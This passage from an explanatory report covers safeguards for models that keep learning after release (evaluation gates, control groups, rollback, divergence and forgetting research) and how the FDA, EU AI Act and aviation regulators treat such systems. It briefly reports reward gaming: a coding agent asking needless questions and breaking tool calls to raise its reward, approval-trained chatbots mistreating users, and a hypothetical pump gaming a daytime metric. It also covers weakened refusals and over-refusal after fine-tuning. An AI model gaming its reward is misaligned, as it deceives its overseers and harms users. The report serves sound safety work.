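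The system should also log the probability of each action when the policy chooses it. Engineers need these probabilities to correct for stale data and to estimate another policy's results from the log. They can also use them to check that the training and live systems match. If the training software recalculates a logged probability with the same weights and gets 0.05 instead of 0.20, the systems don't match. If nearly every logged action has a probability above 0.99, the policy has almost stopped exploring.

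Limiting the size of each update prevents one bad batch from changing the policy drastically, but the policy can still drift slowly towards an exploit through many updates that are each well within the limit.

The next safeguard is an evaluation gate, a set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before release. It catches broken versions and sudden regressions, but it can miss a gradual decline if it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. On 1,000 tasks with an 80% success rate, two equally good versions can easily differ by 2 or 3 percentage points by chance, so a gate might block only drops of more than 3 points. If every update lowers the success rate by 0.2 points, most checkpoints will pass, yet the rate will have fallen by almost 7 points after 34 updates. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference version would reveal the decline after about 15 updates, or three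 days.

Test suites can't show whether live results are changing because of the updates or for some other reason. An operator can find out by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on a fixed policy. If satisfaction falls from 80% to 77% in both groups, something outside the policy is probably the cause. If it falls only among users of the learning policy, the updates probably caused it. If the two groups' habits drift apart, that suggests the learning policy is changing its users' behavior.

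Reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 25,000 ratings from each group. The ratings can come from many checkpoints, but the result then describes the learner's average over that period rather than any single version. Where users affect one another, as in ride-hailing, switchback experiments can replace the separate groups.

Comparing satisfaction scores is of little use if the policy has learned to inflate them, so the operator needs some measures that are not included in the reward, such as how much accepted code programmers delete within a month. In Composer, a falling rate of edits was the sign that the agent was asking needless questions.

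These measures become less independent if engineers reject every checkpoint that does badly on them. With 34 decisions a week, the engineers would be selecting versions that score well for any reason, including an exploit. Reserving a few measures for occasional audits is safer.

If a fault still gets through, the operator has to undo it, and restoring old weights isn't always enough. Suppose false feedback enters the log on Monday and staff find it on Thursday, 14 updates later. If they restore Monday's checkpoint and train it on the same log, the fault will return. They need a record of which data trained each checkpoint to remove the false entries. They should also restore the learning algorithm's state, such as running totals of past gradients, which the bad data will have altered. The genuine feedback from those three days is off-policy for the restored version, so it may be simpler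 to discard it.

Jackson and colleagues describe an evaluation gate, A/B tests and monitoring at Cursor. They don't mention logged probabilities, a permanent fixed-policy group or a way to remove bad data, so it is unclear whether Cursor uses them.

### Sudden divergence

Learning can also fail when the data and reward are sound. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) studies sudden failures in the models that rank YouTube's recommended videos. These models train on data roughly in order from oldest to newest, so they never finish adapting.

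Sometimes a model's error jumps and then returns to normal, usually without lasting damage. In a full divergence, the model's AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and further training doesn't repair it. One model was working normally at training step 198,700. Its error had started to rise by step 198,800, and by step 198,900 the model was useless. Frequent evaluation slows training, so an operator may not check often enough to catch the early rise in error.

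Tang and colleagues attribute divergence to taking steps that are too large where the error curve is steep. In the simplest case, the error is ½cw², where w is a parameter's distance from its best value and c is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes w to

(1 − ηc) × w

With c = 20 and η = 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so the parameter overshoots its best value but ends each step closer to it. With η = 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and after 25 steps the parameter is about 95 times as far from its best value as it was at the start. Learning is stable only if η is below 2/c, which is 0.1 here. The adaptive flight controllers of the 1950s could become unstable by overshooting in the same way.

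Tang and colleagues think that sudden changes in the data make the curve steeper. Recommenders are especially vulnerable because they also need a high learning rate to keep up with those changes. YouTube's models predict several outcomes at once using shared layers, so a bad prediction of one outcome can disrupt the others.

The usual protection, gradient clipping, limits the overall length of the gradient, so it can miss a sharp change in a few parameters. If 10,000 parameters each have a gradient of 0.01, the overall length is 1. If one of those gradients grows a hundredfold to 1, the length rises only to 1.41. Tang and colleagues' method, Clippy, checks the planned change to each parameter. With their settings, no parameter may move by more than 0.01 plus half its current size. If any parameter would exceed its limit, Clippy shrinks the update for that whole layer.

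The researchers tested Clippy on simplified ranking models with 7.5 million to 68 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Without any protection, models of all three sizes diverged. On the largest, Clippy reached an AUC of 72.37%, compared with 72.27% for gradient clipping, a 0.1-point gain that the researchers consider very significant. YouTube now uses Clippy in some of its large production models. An evaluation gate would also keep a diverged model from reaching users, but the company would already have wasted the training.

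### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a sharp loss of old skills when a network learns something new. A coding assistant that spends a month learning mostly from Python programmers might get worse at an older language that few of its users need. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a severe case in which training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 32.5 percentage points. Tests of old skills at the gate can catch this if they include skills that current users rarely need.

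*Loss of plasticity*, a decline in the ability to learn anything new, is harder to notice because a checkpoint can pass every test of its current skills and still be unable to adapt later. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling scores meant that the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

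The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm that developers also use to train language models. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. A stable environment therefore doesn't prevent the problem, perhaps because a learning policy keeps changing the data it trains on.

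In these networks, the weights kept growing and most units became dormant, hardly ever responding to an input. A dormant unit contributes little to learning because it receives almost no gradient. An operator can monitor the share of dormant units and the size of the weights. A more direct test is to train a copy of the current network and a new network on the same data and compare the results. In another image test, Dohare and colleagues found that the older network had an advantage at first but ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch.

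Two remedies worked well. *L2 regularisation* pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. *Continual backpropagation* resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values. For the walking robot, L2 regularisation alone made the weights too small for the policy to settle on good behaviour, and combining it with continual backpropagation worked better. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

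*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on two other proposed remedies: regenerative regularisation, which pulls weights towards their starting values instead of zero, and plasticity injection, which adds new trainable parts to a network. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that on-policy learning, which Cursor uses, had received less attention than other settings.

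Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails to learn a new task, its error curve becomes flat in most directions, so the algorithm has little slope to follow. Divergence happens where the curve is too steep, so measuring curvature could in principle give warning of both failures. But Tang and colleagues found that measuring it during training takes too much computation.

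Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. Their results therefore don't show how many live updates a model like Composer could take before it learned noticeably less well. A company that regularly starts again from a newly trained model may never reach that point.

### When further training weakens refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this even if the new data is harmless. Alssum, Itani and colleagues treat this as a form of catastrophic forgetting in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They gave safety training to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then trained it on mathematics, programming or the classification of film reviews. They then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

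They compared standard training with *dark experience replay*, which stores a set of harmful requests with the safe model's outputs. During later training, it penalises the model for departing from those outputs. The stored set was 5% as large as the new training data.

| New task | Harmless data, standard training | Harmless data, with replay | 10% harmful data, standard training | 10% harmful data, with replay |
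|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 86.9% | 1.7% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 78.3% | 5.9% |

With replay, however, the model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems after training on harmless data, compared with 24.8% without it. After training on partly harmful data with replay, it refused 8.9% to 16.1% of requests that only looked harmful, compared with about 1% under standard training. A gate should therefore test both harmful requests and requests that only look harmful, or an operator could mistake excessive refusal for safety.

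Bach and colleagues removed risky training examples instead of replaying safe ones. They used the size of each example's gradient to measure how strongly it would change the model, and kept the 20% of examples with gradient sizes closest to the median. They trained three models on four tasks in a row and averaged the attack success rate over the stages.

| Model | Standard training | Selected examples |
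|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Randomly chosen examples gave 31.1% on Qwen2.5, so using less data doesn't explain most of the improvement. Gradient clipping gave 31.2%, so a limit on update size can stop a model from diverging while doing little to protect its safety training. Selecting the examples took 51% more computation.

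Bach and colleagues suggest that the riskiest examples are those with very short answers, because safety-trained models tend to write at length and have to change a lot to match them. This is hard to reconcile with Alssum and colleagues' results, in which film reviews with one-word labels did the least damage. The studies used different models and data, and the cause remains uncertain.

Both studies used supervised training on example answers, so we can't use their figures to predict what live reinforcement learning would do. Replay may also protect only the situations that the stored examples cover. Safety examples did little to help the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval. Those chatbots had learned to behave badly towards particular users, which a stored set of ordinary harmful requests would not prevent.

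### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Replay and example selection usually help, but neither guarantees that the next update will be safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provides a guarantee for one chosen measure, such as accuracy on an old task.

1. The operator sets a limit, such as an error rate of at most 10% on the old task.
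2. Software gives each weight a range and calculates the worst error that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce. It looks for the widest ranges that keep this error below the limit.
3. After each update, the software moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end. If a weight's range is 0.45 to 0.58 and an update sets it to 0.70, it becomes 0.58.

The guarantee holds whatever data or learning algorithm produced the update, even if an attacker chose the data. But it is probabilistic, because the software calculates the worst error on a sample. With 1,000 test cases and 99% confidence, the operator must allow a margin of √(ln 100 / 2,000), or 4.8 percentage points, so the worst error on the sample must be at most 5.2% to guarantee an error of at most 10%.

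The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the old task, that the measure has fixed upper and lower limits, and that each unit's output never falls as its input rises. The guarantee covers only the old task, so a model can satisfy it and still learn the new task badly. In one test with handwritten digits, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the software used a sample of that task to decide which weights needed room to change.

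Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small networks, the last layer of a larger image classifier, and single layers on top of frozen language models. The calculated error bounds get looser with each layer, which can leave the early layers of a deep network with almost no room to change. None of the tests involved a reinforcement learning policy. The first assumption is a particular problem for such policies because, when a policy changes, its actions can lead to situations that were rare or absent in the old test cases. The method might certify that a model still refuses a fixed population of harmful requests, but not that a recommender will remain safe as it changes what its users watch.

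## What do regulators require of systems that change after release?

US regulators let manufacturers change a medical device after release if the regulators have already approved the planned changes and the tests each must pass. The EU's AI Act treats planned changes to high-risk systems similarly, but its duties for those systems don't begin until December 2027. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe are still developing their rules. Their approach suits models fixed before use, and neither regulator appears to have a method for approving a model that learns in flight.

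### Medical devices

A medical device maker generally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If each retraining counts as such a change, a maker that retrains monthly would have to apply every month. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed makers to use a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

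According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts.

1. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. It explains how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will get the same version or versions will differ by hospital or patient.
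2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results a new version must achieve.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary describes the same three parts.

The protocol takes the most work. The FDA asks what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift, and how the maker will keep test data out of training and prevent data tampering. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version to detect a slow decline. If the maker can't resolve a version's test failure, it has to record the failure and withhold the version. The FDA also asks how the maker will inform users, monitor harm after each update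 and, where relevant, restore an earlier version.

The guidance is nonbinding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, US law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan can be. In one, the maker of a patient monitor has permission to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects enough emergencies. The retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin. The maker can't market this ability without a new application, because the plan covered neither the claim nor the tests needed to support it. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients,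 as planned. The maker still needs a new application, because it established the correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan.

#### Does the guidance cover continuous learning?

The guidance covers changes that software makes to itself automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning", and allows for updates anywhere from yearly to continuous.

However, the FDA promises only to consider such plans. It says automatic updates add complexity, suggests limiting what they can change, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance learns continuously. In each case, the maker tests a specific new version before releasing it.

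Further guidance may make this clearer. An FDA agenda lists separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle as still to be finalised, and Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports on the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper mentions continuous adjustment after deployment as a possible source of risk but sets no policy. An international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

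### The EU AI Act

Under the Act's definition, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes learning after release optional, so a frozen model can also be an AI system.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment. A code-completion model would not normally be high-risk, but a system that targets job advertisements could be.

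Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must mitigate any such loops that remain. Suppose a recruitment system shows engineering jobs mostly to men, then learns from the resulting clicks that men are more interested in engineering. Article 15(4) clearly covers this. Whether it covers an exploit like Composer's deliberately broken tool calls is less clear, because they raised the reward without involving bias in the usual sense. The Act's general requirements for accuracy and robustness might cover that exploit.

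Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's change control plan, but Article 43(4) doesn't specify how precise the description must be, so a provider might list particular changes or only give limits within which the system can change.

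The exemption in Article 43(4) refers only to systems that continue to learn. Providers that release planned updates to a frozen model can instead rely on the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment.

**Monitoring.** Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, including frozen ones, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that they still comply with the Act. A recital (explanatory passage) reproduced by the AI Act Explorer describes monitoring as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

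In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act. As of December 2026, providers therefore don't yet have to follow the rules on feedback loops, planned changes or monitoring.

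### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between *learned* AI, which stays fixed in use, and *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. In its AI safety roadmap, the FAA calls for separate ways of showing that each is safe.

For learned AI, engineers can assure safety during design and validation, according to the FAA's statement in Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI is harder because it may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and weaken its original safety profile, according to an FAA warning quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A controller that adjusted itself in flight had already contributed to the X-15 accident. The roadmap doesn't rule out learning in operation, but it calls for a method of assessing it without providing one.

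The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and opened it for three months of consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, including supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

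EASA's approach also suits models that are fixed before use. In a 2026 paper on its framework, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within declared operating conditions, and for *configuration control*, which means tracking which version is in service. A model that changed its own weights in flight would create a new version with every update, so evidence about the approved version might no longer apply.

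Under this approach, an airline could still benefit from flight data by recording it, having the manufacturer train a new model on the ground, and installing that model once the regulator accepted it. This would be periodic retraining, with the regulator's review adding to the delay.

EASA's rules may eventually have to cover learning in operation in more detail. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* links this rulemaking to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15(4), on feedback loops. Article 43(4), which contains an exemption for planned changes, is in a different section, so EASA may decide not to adopt that exemption.

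### One dosing device, three versions

Suppose an insulin pump is programmed with a target blood glucose level of 6 millimoles per litre and an assumed drop of 2 millimoles per litre for each unit of insulin. At a reading of 10, the pump gives (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 units. A real pump would also account for food, exercise and insulin already in the body, but the assumed drop per unit is enough to show how three versions of the pump differ.

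- In the frozen version, the assumed effect stays at 2. The dose still depends on the patient's readings, but the rule doesn't change.
- In the version with planned updates, the maker retrains the model every six months on many patients' records, tests it and sends the new version to every pump.
- The continuously learning version adjusts the assumed effect for each patient after every dose. If 2 units lower a patient's glucose by only 3, the effect was 1.5 per unit, so the pump moves its estimate from 2 towards 1.5. At 1.5, it would give 2.67 units for a reading of 10.

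The table shows how each regime would probably treat them. Aviation rules don't apply to an insulin pump, so the last column covers an aircraft system that learns in the same way.

| Version | FDA | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Comparable aircraft system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | One authorisation, unless the maker later makes a significant change | One conformity assessment, then monitoring | Assessment during design and validation |
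| Planned updates | No new application if the maker follows an authorised plan | No new assessment if the first one covered the changes | Probably a review of each new fixed version |
| Continuous learning | The maker can propose a plan, but the FDA may not accept it | The same exemption for planned changes, plus the duty on feedback loops | No established method of approval |

The version with planned updates fits the FDA's guidance best. The maker could promise that no more than 1% of readings will be dangerously low in a test on new patients' data. It can then release an updated model that achieves 0.8% and passes its other tests, but has to keep the current version in service if the result is 1.4%. The maker would need to submit a new application to extend the pump to children if the FDA had authorised it only for adults.

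For the continuously learning version, the maker could set the kind of boundary the FDA suggests. If the assumed effect must stay between 1.6 and 2.4, the dose for a reading of 10 will always be between 1.67 and 2.5 units. The maker can test the pump at both limits and at several points between them before applying. This is practical for one number but much harder for a network with thousands of weights, because values that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

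### Where the texts give no clear answer

The maker of the continuously learning pump might argue that the pump is frozen because the formula for updating the assumed effect never changes, and that the effect is a stored measurement, like the patient's weight. The FDA's guidance covers adaptations to individual patients, but it gives no test for distinguishing a patient setting from a change to the model. The AI Act doesn't define "continue to learn." An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory raises the same problem.

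It is also unclear what the maker would have to test. The FDA expects performance tests on modified versions, but 10,000 pumps that each update four times a day would produce 40,000 versions daily. The maker would want approval for the learning procedure and its limits, so that it didn't have to test every version. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic updates suggests this might be possible, but the guidance doesn't explain what evidence would be enough. It also recommends telling users about the device's current performance, without explaining how to do this for a device that differs between patients and changes every few hours.

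This pump learns from an error, as an adaptive flight controller does, so it doesn't have to experiment. A pump that learned from a reward might have to explore by trying different doses. The FDA asks whether a maker's data collection complies with the rules for research on people, but it doesn't say when a trial dose from an authorised device would count as research.

Approval of a device can be more complicated when the device is sold with a drug. In one FDA example, a company sells an imaging system together with a drug and wants to release a version for a different dosing regimen. The company may need a new application because its plan didn't include that change. It is unclear from the guidance whether a plan could have included it, since the recommendations don't cover changes to the drug part of such a product.

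Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 15(4) directly addresses a reward that the device learns to exploit. Suppose the pump's reward is the share of daytime readings close to the target. Higher doses might improve this score while making glucose dangerously low at night, when nobody takes a reading. The FDA asks makers how they will check that a gain on one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss on another. This check would reveal the problem only if the maker's tests included night-time readings.
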